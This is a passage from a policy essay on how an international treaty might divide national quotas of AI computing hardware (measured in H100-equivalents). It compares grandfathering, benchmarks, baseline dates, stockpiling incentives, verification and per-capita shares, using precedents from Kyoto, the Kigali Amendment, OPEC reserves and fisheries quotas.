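Free compute quotas could produce windfalls in the same way. Suppose an H100e rents for $2 an hour and a cap halves the stock, cutting American holdings from 14.4 million H100e to 7.2 million. Their owners would earn less than before if the price rose to $3, but more if it rose above $4, with their customers paying the difference. Nobody knows how high the price would go, though buyers who already can't get enough chips would probably bid it up steeply. The United States could tax the gain, but it would have no obligation to share the proceeds with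 countries whose quotas are tiny.

From 2013 the EU stopped giving free allowances to most power generators and made them buy allowances at auction. Industry still gets free allowances, but they are now based on a benchmark for each product, such as steel. The benchmark is the average emissions per tonne of the most efficient 10% of plants, and a company gets that many allowances for each tonne it produced in the past. A company therefore no longer gets extra allowances for having emitted more per tonne than its competitors.

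### Benchmarks for AI companies

Bornstein and Bedi propose using this method for AI, mainly to save energy and help small companies. A governing body would give each large AI company a yearly power allowance for inference. They would exempt training because they fear that capping it would harm research. The allowances would be free, since companies might move to countries without the scheme if they had to pay.

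They consider grandfathering and reject it for two reasons that they take from research on carbon markets: it gives companies less incentive to invest in efficient technology, and policymakers don't prefer it. They also reject equal allowances for every company, which would force firms with hundreds of millions of users to turn customers away. Their own formula multiplies three numbers:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

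The output is the number of operations the company runs, and the benchmark is the power allowed per operation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the governing body can raise or lower it, for example to reward clean energy.

Suppose two companies each run 100 units of operations, but the efficient one uses 80 units of power and the wasteful one uses 120. Grandfathering by past power use gives them quotas of 80 and 120, so the wasteful company gets 50% more for the same work. With a benchmark of 1 unit of power per unit of operations, each gets 100, and the efficient company can sell its spare 20 to the other.

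This corrects for waste but not for size. A company that runs ten times as many operations gets ten times the allowance, and because output has no limit, the total allowance has none either. The scheme therefore couldn't cap compute without another rule to scale down everyone's allowance.

A benchmark of this kind applied to countries would also put China at a large disadvantage. Chinese chips use so much more power for the same work that an allowance based on the efficiency of chips elsewhere would cover only about 40% of China's operations. China would have to buy allowances for the rest or leave chips idle. Export controls that keep the most efficient chips from China would then hurt it twice, by raising its power use and by leaving it short of allowances. There is no obvious better benchmark for a compute quota, because nobody has agreed on a unit of useful AI output comparable to a tonne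 of steel.

One result in Bornstein and Bedi's model bears on every formula. A company chooses the number of operations

*x* = (*k* / (*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k* + 1))

where *a* is the running cost of an operation, *b* is the market price of permission to run one, and *k* describes how fast performance improves with more operations. The number of free allowances doesn't appear. With *k* = 1 and *a* = 0.01, introducing an allowance price of 0.01 cuts use from 10 units to about 7, whether the company got many allowances or none. The free allocation only decides who pays whom. Countries that traded quotas freely would behave the same way, but governments that regard compute as a military asset would probably refuse to sell, and then the initial division would be close to the final one.

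An auction avoids free allocation. In "Plan A", a 2026 proposal by Larsen and colleagues, countries agree to cap the production of computing hardware and robots, then auction tradable permits. The state pays out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that this spreads the income but leaves the hardware with a narrow group of owners. An auction would prevent windfalls like Europe's, but it wouldn't give poorer countries any more compute.

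### Kyoto's 1990 baseline

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 shows what can go wrong when the baseline is old. It limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions in 2008 to 2012 to a percentage of their 1990 level, and Russia and Ukraine accepted limits of 100%. But their economies had collapsed after the Soviet Union ended. By 1997 Russia's emissions were more than a third below the 1990 level, and Ukraine's had fallen by about half. Both had surpluses without any climate policy, roughly 6 billion tonnes for Russia and 2.5 billion for Ukraine over the five years. Critics called the surplus "hot air". Ukraine sold some of it to Japan, which could count the purchase towards its own target.

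Several other countries could choose their baseline. Poland used 1988 and Hungary the average of 1985 to 1987, when their emissions were higher. At Doha in 2012, the parties agreed to cancel any allowance for the next period that exceeded a country's average emissions in 2008 to 2010, which removed future surpluses of this kind. Ukraine protested the decision.

No major holder's compute is shrinking as Russia's emissions did, but shares are shifting quickly enough to leave some countries with spare quota. A compute treaty could copy the Doha rule and cancel any quota a country has not filled after some years. That would prevent sales of hot air, but it would also give poor countries a deadline for buying chips they may not be able to afford.

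### How the baseline date changes the American share

The US share of newly supplied compute has risen since 2024, reaching 78% in the first half of 2026 according to Banyan Hill's yearly figures, so a later baseline gives the US a larger quota.

Turning these yearly figures into shares of the stock requires knowing the size of the stock at each date. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which puts it at about 6 million H100e at the end of 2024. The last row of the table assumes that the stock reaches 47.5 million by the end of 2026 and that the United States keeps taking 78% of new compute.

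| Baseline | US share of the stock | US quota at a cap of 20 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | about 62% | 12.4 million |
| End of 2025 | about 69% | 13.8 million |
| Mid-2026 | about 72% | 14.4 million |
| End of 2026 | about 74% | 14.8 million |

Moving the baseline from the end of 2024 to the middle of 2026 raises the United States' quota by 2 million H100e, as much as China holds in the example. With the earlier baseline, the United States would have to retire 2 million of its 14.4 million H100e, and the fill rate would drop to 90% or less.

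China would therefore press for an early date and the United States for a late one. Announcing a future date would be worse for both, since everyone would rush to buy before it. Chips are delivered so quickly that even a few months matter. Broadcom, which builds TPUs with Google, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

### Does a freeze favour the United States?

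The most common objection to grandfathering is that it makes a temporary lead permanent. The usual comparison is with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which also sets a baseline, recognizing as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. China qualified because it had tested in 1964. India did not test until 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and it has never done so.

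*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would extend today's export controls, and expects the same criticism, that it unfairly allows only some states to have a dangerous capability. It replies that the controls already affect the whole world market and will continue because both American parties support them. That is a fair reply for export controls, which the United States can impose alone, but a quota treaty needs the signatures of the countries it would disadvantage, and they can refuse.

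China's objection would be especially strong. 何 reports that, because of American export controls, decisions in Washington directly affect how much of the world's AI capacity each country gets. A holdings-based quota would turn the effect of those controls into a limit in a treaty that China itself had signed. But some of China's shortfall is its own choice. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, relays a Reuters report that Chinese regulators have told new data-centre projects with state funding to use only domestic chips.

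Whether the freeze would help the United States depends on what its share would otherwise become. The recent trend suggests that the share would keep rising. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, also expects compute to stay concentrated in the United States, given where companies are building the largest clusters. If the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and the United States keeps taking 78% of new compute, its share will be about 76% at the end of 2027. A freeze at the mid-2026 level would leave its share four percentage points lower.

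Forecasts of Chinese chip output support the same conclusion. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Low manufacturing yields are a large part of the problem. Heffernan cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that 26% of the 7-nanometre chips made by SMIC, China's main foundry, are usable, compared with 90% at TSMC. China's 10% of the world's compute includes imported and smuggled chips. If it could no longer get either, its share of new compute would fall well below 10%, so a 10% quota would give it more than it could otherwise expect.

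Longer-term forecasts are less favourable to the United States. Europe 2031 projects shares of world compute, measured in gigawatts, for its scenario, and an earlier draft of the same page quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Forecast | Year | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2026 | 87% | 11% | about 2% |
| AI Futures Project | 2030 | 84% | nearly 16% | almost nothing |
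| Europe 2031, if present policies continue | 2031 | just under 70% | 15% | 16% |
| Europe 2031, if Europe builds far more | 2031 | about 60% | about 13.5% | about 26% |

The two groups agree about China but not about other countries, because the AI Futures Project puts nearly all Western compute in the United States, while Europe 2031 counts announced projects in the Gulf, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, some of which will probably never be built. The consultancy Deloitte also predicts that companies outside the United States and China will double the share of AI compute they manage, to about 20% by 2030.

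China's gain looks much smaller when measured in H100e. In Europe 2031, China's share of the gigawatts rises from 11.5% to 15%. If Chinese chips stay 40% as efficient as others, its share of the compute rises from about 5% to between 6% and 7%. A freeze in H100e would then lower China's 2031 share by less than two percentage points.

Heffernan expects a bigger change because of energy. China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, and Morgan Stanley estimates that American data centres will be 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. But by Heffernan's own estimate, the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity at the end of 2026. China has too few chips to use its spare electricity, so the argument holds only if its chip factories improve a great deal. There has been some progress, as the Chinese memory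 maker CXMT has begun small-scale production of HBM3E, a recent generation of the high-bandwidth memory whose shortage limits Huawei's output.

On this evidence, a freeze would probably leave the United States with a share a few percentage points lower than it would otherwise have over the next year or two. After that, it might protect the American share more against new data centres in the Gulf, India and Europe than against China. Countries that have almost no compute now, and only plans for the next five years, have the best reason to object.

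### Freezing the stock or freezing the shares

A treaty could fix countries' shares in two ways. It could freeze each country's stock of chips, allowing new ones only as replacements. Or it could let the cap grow and freeze only the shares, so that every quota grows at the same rate.

Freezing the stock would cancel all further additions, and in absolute terms the United States would lose far more than China. On the extrapolation to the end of 2027, the world would add nearly 90 million H100e after mid-2026, and the United States would get almost 70 million of them. China would get about 9 million if it kept its 10% share, and 3 or 4 million if it got only 4%. American companies, which have planned and financed most of the new data centres, would bear most of the loss, even though the American lead over China would stay at seven to one.

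Frozen shares of a growing cap are easier for American companies to accept, but some countries may be unable to fill their larger quotas. Suppose the cap rises from 20 to 40 million H100e in one year. The American quota goes from 14.4 to 28.8 million, the Chinese from 2 to 4 million and the African from 20,000 to 40,000. China needs 2 million new H100e to fill its quota. If it obtained only 4% of the 20 million that the world may add, it would get 800,000 and leave 1.2 million of its quota unused. About 97% of the global cap would still be filled if every other country used its full quota. China would have a surplus much like Russia's under Kyoto, but caused by a shortage of chips.

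If the treaty allowed trade, China could sell its unused quota to American companies, or the United States could sell China the chips to fill it. Washington would probably prefer that American companies buy the quota. IFP argues that as long as factories can't make more chips, the United States loses more compute than China gains with every H200 it exports, because the same production lines could make faster chips for American customers.

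If the cap grows, the parties can also leave existing holdings alone and divide only the growth by another rule, which would shift the shares gradually. In the example, dividing the second 20 million equally between the United States and everybody else would cut the American share from 72% to 61% in one year, without the United States retiring any chips.

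## Stop countries from stockpiling before the baseline

If quotas are based on existing holdings, governments gain by buying chips before inspectors count them. Suppose negotiators announced in January that inspectors would measure every country's holdings in December. A chip that arrived in November would raise the country's quota for as long as the treaty lasted, even if nobody ever used it.

### What one extra chip adds to a quota

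Let *h* be a country's holdings, X the world stock and C the cap, so that the country's share *s* is *h* / X and its quota is C × *h* / X. If the country buys one more H100e and nobody else buys anything, its quota becomes C × (*h* + 1) / (X + 1). Subtracting the old quota from the new one gives

gain = C × (X − *h*) / (X × (X + 1))

Since X is in the millions, X + 1 is practically the same as X, and the gain is very nearly

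gain ≈ (1 − *s*) × C / X

The factor 1 − *s* appears because a purchase also raises the total that the formula divides by, which reduces the quota that each existing chip earns, including the buyer's own. A country with few chips loses little this way. In the example, where the cap and the stock are both 20 million H100e, one extra H100e adds 0.90 to the quota of China, which holds 10% of the stock, and 0.28 to that of the United States, which holds 72%. Africa would gain almost a full unit.

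If China bought a million H100e before the count, its quota would rise from 2 million to about 2.86 million. The American quota would fall by 690,000, and the other parties would together lose the remaining 170,000. If the United States bought a million instead, its quota would rise by only about 270,000.

The return on the purchase depends on how much the right to hold an H100e is worth once the cap applies. If the cap makes compute scarce, that right could be worth more than the hardware. But each extra chip adds less quota if the global stock outgrows the cap. With a stock of 47.5 million H100e at the end of 2026 and a cap of 20 million, one extra H100e adds 0.38 to China's quota and 0.12 to the US quota.

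If every country increased its holdings by 25%, the stock would rise to 25 million H100e, but shares and quotas would stay the same, and the treaty would oblige the parties to retire 5 million H100e. At up to $30,000 each, they would have spent as much as $150 billion on chips they had to switch off. But a country that didn't buy more while others did would get a smaller quota. If China stayed at 2 million while everyone else bought 25% more, its quota would fall to 1.63 million.

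### When the factories are sold out

The derivation assumes that an extra purchase adds to the world's stock. In 2026 it mostly doesn't, because chipmakers already sell everything they can make. TSMC's chief executive put demand for its advanced processes at about three times what the company could produce, according to the Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). Customers have booked TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, and a new factory takes two to four years to build. A government that wants more chips before the baseline has to get chips that would otherwise go to another buyer.

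The gain then depends on where the other buyer is. If that buyer is abroad, the world stock stays at X, the winner's quota rises by C / X and the loser's falls by the same amount. In the example, that is one full H100e, whatever the country's share. If the other buyer is in the same country, the country's quota doesn't change. An American company that displaced buyers at random would displace another American buyer about 72% of the time, so the average gain would still be 0.28 H100e. But a government can choose whom to displace, and when it blocks an export and the chip stays at home, its country gets the full gain.

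The United States has the weakest incentive to add chips to the stock, but in a sold-out market it has a strong incentive to withhold exports, and it is better placed to do so than any other country. Supply would shift quickly to other buyers. When regulatory uncertainty stalled sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity to a newer chip that OpenAI, Google and other American firms had ordered, according to CNAS. Nvidia had commercial reasons, but if a baseline had been coming, the switch would also have moved quota from China to the United States.

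Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of American technology controls, compares the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese firms. In 2027 the ratio is 7 to 1 if Washington strikes deals with Beijing and 12 to 1 if it enforces its controls strictly. With an American quota of 14.4 million H100e, those ratios would give China about 2.1 million or 1.2 million. These figures show the size of the effect but don't predict a quota, because the study's Chinese figure includes chips rented abroad, which a count by location would leave out.

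A country with small holdings that wanted to stockpile would have trouble finding supply. Chipmakers have committed much of their output under long contracts, so extra capacity is sometimes unavailable at any price. A late buyer could place orders with several suppliers and cancel the surplus, as car and electronics makers did during the pandemic shortage. Manufacturers expanded to meet that inflated demand and lost a great deal of money, and CNAS thinks those losses still make them cautious about building. A rush before a baseline would give them another reason to doubt that orders reflect real demand.

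### Chips and memory bought ahead of export controls

Chinese companies have shown how quickly buyers can bring purchases forward. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia's A800 chips, $1 billion of it for delivery that year. The United States banned the A800 that October. In the first three months of 2025, Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth of its weaker successor, the H20, according to The Information. The United States began to require export licences for it in April.

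Chinese companies also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory before the American ban in December 2024. Reuters reported that August that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling Samsung's memory, and that China had provided about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this product in the first half of the year. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei had collected 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C chips. At roughly three-quarters of an H100 each, those chips would come to about 1.2 million H100e, more than half of what China holds in the example.

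These buyers feared losing access to the chips, which is a stronger motive than a few points of quota. Not all orders become deliveries, either. Nvidia announced a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and commitments it could no longer use. Still, the episodes show that large buyers can react within months to a rule they only expect. The memory case raises another difficulty because Huawei's stacks were parts, and an inspector who counted only finished chips would have missed them. Huawei could have assembled the chips after the baseline, or hurried to finish them before it if its government wanted a larger quota.

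### Refrigerants in the Kigali baseline years

The closest precedent for announcing a baseline in advance is the Kigali Amendment of 2016. It added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that strongly warm the climate, to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. For China and most other developing countries, the baseline is their average HFC consumption in 2020 to 2022, plus 65% of an earlier baseline for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the older refrigerants that HFCs replaced, according to *Kigali Amendment* by the industry body EFCTC. Countries therefore knew more than three years in advance which years would count.

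Chinese manufacturers expected their market shares in those years to determine their future quotas, so some sold at a loss to gain share. Shanghai Metals Market's *Air conditioning start-up in peak season* (2021) compares two of the largest. Juhua raised its refrigerant production and sales by more than 20% in 2020, and its profit fell by 87–90%. Sanmei cut production by 6% and sales by 20% over the first three quarters, and its profit fell by about 60%. Investors generally preferred Juhua's strategy. The price of R32, the refrigerant in household air conditioners, fell by 1,000 yuan to about 12,500 yuan a tonne in March 2021, at the start of the peak season.

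The refrigerant race was possible because about half of China's HFC production capacity was idle. Its plants could make 1.68 million tonnes a year but made 811,000 tonnes in 2020, according to the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies. AI chip factories have no such idle capacity in 2026, so a race for compute would raise prices, whereas the refrigerant race lowered them. China froze new capacity for five common HFCs on January 1, 2022, two years before the treaty required it, according to Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants*. By then two of the three baseline years were over, and the existing plants could still have doubled their output.

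China ended up with a higher HFC cap than it needed. In 2023 it consumed HFCs equivalent to 769 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, 85% of its cap, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants*. Even after a 10% cut due in 2029, it could use 45 million tonnes more than it did in 2023.

The race doesn't explain all of that slack. Green Cooling Initiative's *Risks to environmental integrity of the Paris Agreement* (2021) blames the 65% supplement. Negotiators had assumed that developing countries would still be using HCFCs at that level in 2020, but many used international funding to cut them much faster and still received the full supplement. A compute treaty that added a "development allowance" to each poor country's baseline could repeat this mistake even if no country stockpiled.

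The quotas did become valuable, so in hindsight Juhua's losses in 2020 look like an investment. Prices of R32 and other HFCs rose steadily in 2024 and 2025, and China increased its production quotas for 2026 to ease the shortage, according to CHEAA, the Chinese household appliance association.

### OPEC's oil reserves

OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, began setting production quotas for its members in the 1980s, based partly on their oil reserves. Each government reported its own reserves, and one after another they announced enormous increases.

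| Member | Reserves before (billion barrels) | Reserves after (billion barrels) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi | 31 | 92 | 197% |
| Iraq | 47.1 | 100 | 112% |
| Iran | 48.8 | 92.9 | 90% |
| Saudi Arabia | 172.6 | 257.6 | 49% |
| Kuwait | 66.7 | 92.7 | 39% |

The Abu Dhabi figures come from Oil & Gas Journal's *Just how much oil does the Middle East really have*. The others come from The Christian Science Monitor's *Does OPEC really have 80 percent of the world's oil* and rest on US government data. Each jump happened within a single year. Sources differ by a year or two on the dates, but Oil & Gas Journal's *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data* puts the total increase by five members between 1984 and 1988 at 237 billion barrels.

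Kuwait was the first to raise its reported oil reserves. In 1988 Abu Dhabi reported 92 billion barrels, exactly the same as Kuwait, while Iran reported 93 billion and Iraq a round 100 billion. None of them had found a significant new field, and oil prices were falling, as The Geography of Transport Systems' *Estimated Oil Reserves, Selected OPEC Countries, 1980-1991* points out. It happened again in 2010, when Iraq, then outside the quota system but likely to rejoin it, raised its figure from 115 to 143 billion barrels. Within days Iran raised its own from 138 to 150 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's reserves reflect politics*.

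The quota motive is only an inference, though a persuasive one. Some of the revision was probably legitimate, because the American companies that made the earlier estimates had been too conservative. Washington Monthly's *Kuwait's Oil Reserves* guesses that the true figures lie about halfway between the 1980 and 1990 estimates. The increases were easy to make because nobody else could check them. An oil minister could add 50 billion barrels by issuing a statement, whereas a country that claims another million H100e can be asked to show the chips.

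### Fishing for a catch history

Regulators who replace open fishing with individual quotas usually base each boat's share on its past catch. Fishers who see the change coming therefore have a reason to fish more, even at a loss.

Whole fleets did something similar in the South Pacific, where governments began negotiating a regional fisheries agreement in 2006. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported in 2012 that trawlers from Europe, Asia and Latin America had rushed there to catch jack mackerel before binding limits arrived. The head of the Dutch trawler owners' association told the reporters that owners who waited risked being shut out. The consortium reported that the stock had fallen from about 30 million tonnes to less than 3 million in two decades, but the rush can explain only part of that decline because overfishing began long before the talks.

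This is the precedent most like a compute treaty, because the parties were states, the talks took years and the rush began while the rules were still undecided. A rumour that existing holdings would affect quotas would be enough for governments to start buying chips, even before they saw a formula.

### False counts before and after the baseline

Before the baseline, a government can also cheat by overstating its holdings, which is cheaper than buying chips. It could declare scrapped chips, claim chips that another country also claims, or move the same servers from one inspected site to the next. If China held 2 million H100e and declared 2.5 million, its quota would be 2.44 million, and it could later add real chips up to that limit.

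After the baseline the incentive reverses, because every declared chip uses up quota. A country that expects this may prefer to hide some chips from the start. Each hidden H100e lowers its quota by (1 − *s*) × C / X, but it keeps the chip itself outside the cap, so

net gain from hiding = 1 − (1 − *s*) × C / X

When the cap equals the existing stock, the gain from hiding chips is 0.10 for China and 0.72 for the United States, so the United States has more reason to hide chips even though it has less reason to stockpile them. A tighter cap raises the gain for both countries. If the cap is half the stock, the gain is 0.55 for China and 0.86 for the United States. The formula leaves out the chance of getting caught, which is probably higher for American companies because most of their chips are in large, well-known data centres and their shareholders expect to hear about them.

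Under the ozone treaty, it can be hard to tell cheating from bad bookkeeping. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Secretariat* (2026), Mali has asked to raise its HFC figure for 2020 from 81,130 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to 1,414,693, with similar changes for 2021 and 2022. This would lift its limit from about 400,000 tonnes to roughly 1.5 million, just under the almost 1.6 million it consumed in 2025. The figures could mean that Mali's old records missed most of its imports, or that it wants a baseline to fit its present use. The treaty's compliance committee has not yet decided. Belize asked to lower its 2021 figure from 1,137,903 tonnes to 112,035, and the committee recommended accepting the change.

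Countries also correct their figures after learning that they are over the limit. Eritrea first reported 169,266 tonnes for 2024 against a limit of 169,249, then amended the figure to 169,245. Mozambique cut its figure from 1,184,182 tonnes to 652,110, about half a percent below its limit. Both may have fixed honest mistakes. A compute treaty could make such amendments harder to abuse by requiring each country to list its chips by serial number. A government that changed its total would then have to identify the chips it had missed or miscounted. Serial numbers would also expose any server listed by two countries.

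A penalty could reduce the quota itself. Bornstein and Bedi would let the governing body cut a company's allowance by lowering its assistance factor if the company broke the rules the year before. If the same rule applied to countries, a factor of 0.9 would reduce China's quota in the example by 200,000 H100e and the United States' quota by 1.44 million.

### What each safeguard costs

The table shows how much quota a country would gain under different rules from buying one extra H100e during 2026. It assumes a world stock of 6 million H100e at the end of 2024, 20 million at the end of 2025 and 47.5 million at the end of 2026, a cap of 20 million, and constant shares.

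| Rule | Gain for a country holding 10% | Gain for a country holding 72% |
|---|---|---|
| Count at the end of 2026 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Average of holdings at the end of 2024, 2025 and 2026 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Average of shares at the same three dates | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Count at the end of 2026, with chips delivered that year at half weight | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Half the quota by holdings at the end of 2026, half by population | 0.19 | 0.06 |
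| Count at the end of 2025 | 0 | 0 |

Only a baseline earlier than the announcement completely removes the incentive to stockpile. When American fishery regulators start to consider quotas, they publish a "control date" and warn that catches after it may not count. For the Pacific whiting fishery they chose November 2003, though the quotas began only in 2011. Some companies had increased their catch between those dates, and they sued. A court told the regulator to reconsider, the regulator kept the date, and an appeals court upheld that decision.

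The United States would resist an early baseline date for compute because it would shrink its quota. Inspectors also can't go back and count the chips that existed in 2024, so they would have to rely on sales records and estimates. The date would also deter stockpiling only if governments believed it would hold. The Kigali Amendment gave a second group of developing countries a later baseline, 2024 to 2026. If India expected a similar concession in a compute treaty, it would keep buying chips regardless of the date.

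**Averages over several years.** Averaging helps much less than it seems to when the stock is growing this fast. If negotiators average holdings, 2026 alone makes up 65% of the three-year total. Averaging shares instead gives each year equal weight and cuts the gain from a late purchase to a third, but it makes early purchases very valuable. A chip bought before the end of 2024 would count in all three years, and the country with 10% would gain about 1.4 H100e of quota from it. That does no harm if the years are already over, but announcing the window in advance, as negotiators did at Kigali, would move the rush to its first year.

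A baseline window can also include unusual years. The Kigali baseline years included the pandemic, and according to a Taiwan government report on the 2022 meeting, the parties asked developing countries for figures back to 2018 so that they could discuss changing the baselines. Alaska's halibut regulators dealt with this problem by letting each boat owner count the best five of the seven years from 1984 to 1990. For compute, this rule would mostly let countries drop their early years, when they had few chips.

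A baseline could discount recent purchases, but halving the weight of chips delivered in 2026 lowers the small holder's gain only from 0.38 to 0.27. The rule discounts everyone else's new chips too, which shrinks the total that each country's holdings are divided by. A deep discount comes close to an earlier baseline and has the same drawbacks, which fall mostly on countries that started building late, such as India. It also creates a trade in old chips, because buyers could import used processors with early delivery dates. The rule would therefore have to use the date when a chip entered the country.

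**Proof of installation.** The baseline could include only chips that inspectors find running in a data centre with enough power. Stockpilers would then need buildings and electricity as well as chips, and some could not get them in time. Microsoft still named energy as its main constraint in late 2025, according to CNAS. However, stockpilers who went ahead anyway would waste the buildings too. The rule would also hurt honest buyers if the millions of H100e awaiting installation earned no quota but still counted against it, because the countries that hold them would start above their limits.

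Quotas based on criteria that change slowly discourage stockpiling. A government cannot raise its population much before the baseline date, so a quota based on population gives it no reason to stockpile. If only half the quota depends on holdings, each stockpiled chip gains a country half as much quota. The drawback is a lower fill rate.

Negotiators could also agree on a standstill, under which no country adds chips while they talk. This would be easier to police than most arms limits because few factories make the chips, but the companies waiting for those chips would lose billions for a treaty that might never come. Putting the cap into effect soon after it is agreed would cost them less. The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect three days after it was published, according to ChinaTalk. But analysts had been calling for the rule for a year, which gave tenants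 time to prepare, and existing suppliers have ninety days to obtain licences. A treaty among dozens of governments would give far more advance warning.

The best combination is probably to choose a past date as the baseline in the first session of the talks, and to list all chips by serial number as soon as inspectors can. The list would show how much each country's holdings had changed since the baseline, and so how many chips it had to retire, but would not be used to set quotas.

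### Signs in customs and sales data

Stockpiling moves purchases earlier, so it should appear as a surge before the baseline and a slump after it. If compute sales grow 2.5-fold a year, a country that received 100,000 H100e in one quarter would normally receive about 126,000 and 158,000 in the next two. Deliveries of 200,000 before the baseline and 84,000 after it would add up to the same total, but would suggest that buyers bought early to raise the country's baseline.

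Reported imports of the substances that the ozone treaty controls rose from 478,000 tonnes in 2020 to 663,000 in 2022, the last baseline year for most developing countries, then fell to 607,000 in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The number of importing countries that reported hardly changed, so wider reporting explains little of the rise. The pattern fits stockpiling before the baseline closed, but it is weak evidence on its own. The figures cover all controlled substances and all countries, and recovery from the pandemic must account for part of the rise.

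Comparing two parties' records of the same shipment is more informative. Exporters named the destination for 99% of the tonnage they reported in 2024, while importers named the source for only 72%. The Secretariat sends importing countries the totals that exporters recorded for them. Chipmakers could supply similar data. The new American rule already requires monthly reports from exporters who use its licence exemption for American buyers shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. National declarations should also total no more than manufacturers have sold. If countries declared 22 million H100e when manufacturers had sold only 20 million, at least 2 million would be fictitious or counted twice.

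Inspectors could also check declared chips against electricity use, which is harder to fake. A country that declares another million H100e in operation should be drawing roughly another gigawatt, and if its grid shows no such load, the chips are in a warehouse or don't exist. Production capacity provided a similar check on OPEC's reserves. In 1989, after OPEC's members had announced their larger reserves, a report to the US Department of Energy concluded that their production capacity had fallen by 36% since 1979, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Study Says OPEC Oil Production Capacity Declined 36% Since 1979*. Capacity can shrink for lack of investment while the oil stays in the ground, so this did not disprove the claims, but it gave outsiders a reason to doubt them.

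## Equal shares per person or per country

Stockpiling chips gains a country nothing if its quota depends on its population. Let *Pᵢ* be the country's population, P the population of all the parties together and C the cap. Then

quota of country *i* = (*Pᵢ* / P) × C

With a cap of 20 million H100e and 8.2 billion people, a country gets about 2,430 H100e per million people, or one for every 412 people. The table applies the formula to the example, with the last three columns in millions of H100e. As before, the quotas are calculated from the example's inputs, and nobody has proposed them.

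| Party | H100e held now per million people | Quota | To retire | Quota left unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41,500 | 0.84 | 13.56 | 0 |
| China | 1,400 | 3.44 | 0 | 1.44 |
| European Union | 1,800 | 1.09 | 0 | 0.29 |
| United Kingdom | 2,900 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Japan | 3,300 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| India | 140 | 3.56 | 0 | 3.36 |
| Gulf states | 6,600 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Africa | 13 | 3.77 | 0 | 3.75 |
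| Rest of the world | 570 | 6.68 | 0 | 5.10 |
| World | 2,430 | 20 | 13.94 | 13.94 |

With equal shares per person, the United States would keep 6% of its chips. China could hold 72% more than it does now, India about 18 times as much and Africa almost 190 times as much.

The United States has about 30 times as much AI compute per person as China, 300 times as much as India and 3,200 times as much as Africa. The Indian and African figures depend on a guess about how the smaller holdings are divided, but other kinds of computing show gaps of a similar size. According to the World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress, the United States has 200 times as many secure internet servers per person as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as low-income countries. These are ordinary web servers, so they are weak evidence about AI chips. High-income countries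 had 97% of the capacity of the world's 500 leading supercomputers in June 2025, while middle-income countries other than China and India had 1%.

### A 70% cut on the first day

A per-capita rule with a nominal cap equal to the existing stock would be very harsh in practice, because only 6.1 million of the 20 million H100e would stay in service, a fill rate of 30%. A holdings-based cap of 6.1 million would leave just as much compute running, but the United States would have 4.4 million H100e instead of 0.84 million.

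Equal shares per person would also immediately reverse the order of the two largest holders, leaving the United States with less than half as much compute as China. I doubt any American government would sign such a treaty, however high the cap.

Changing the size of the cap doesn't help much. Lowering it to 10 million H100e raises the fill rate to 48%, but the rate reaches 100% only at about 106,000 H100e, where Africa's share is no more than the 20,000 it already has. The United States could keep all of its 14.4 million only under a cap of about 340 million, 17 times the stock in the example. The world would reach that total in early 2029 if the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year. Negotiators could therefore phase the rule in, as the climate proposal "contraction and convergence" would do for emissions.

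### Moving the unused quota

The parties could keep more chips running by moving either the chips or the quota. Moving the chips would mean shipping 13.6 million H100e, worth up to $400 billion at $30,000 each, out of the United States. The countries that received them would need enough electricity to run them. Africa's quota would draw nearly 4 gigawatts, close to what Nigeria's national grid usually delivers to the whole country. The World Bank lists electricity as an obstacle for poorer countries, along with high entry costs, a shortage of cloud expertise and weak local demand.

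American companies could instead install their own chips in India or Kenya, where the chips would count towards the host's quota. But 94% of the compute now in the United States would then be in buildings where a foreign government controls the power supply.

It would be far cheaper to leave the chips where they are and pay for the quota. Rasmussen (2025), in *The Themis Mechanism*, describes such a scheme for greenhouse gases. Every year each member country reports its average emissions per person. A country above the average of all members pays for the excess, a country below it receives money, and the members set the price for the following year by voting, with the median vote deciding. For compute, the yearly payment would be

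payment by country *i* = *p* × (*Hᵢ* − *Pᵢ* × *a*)

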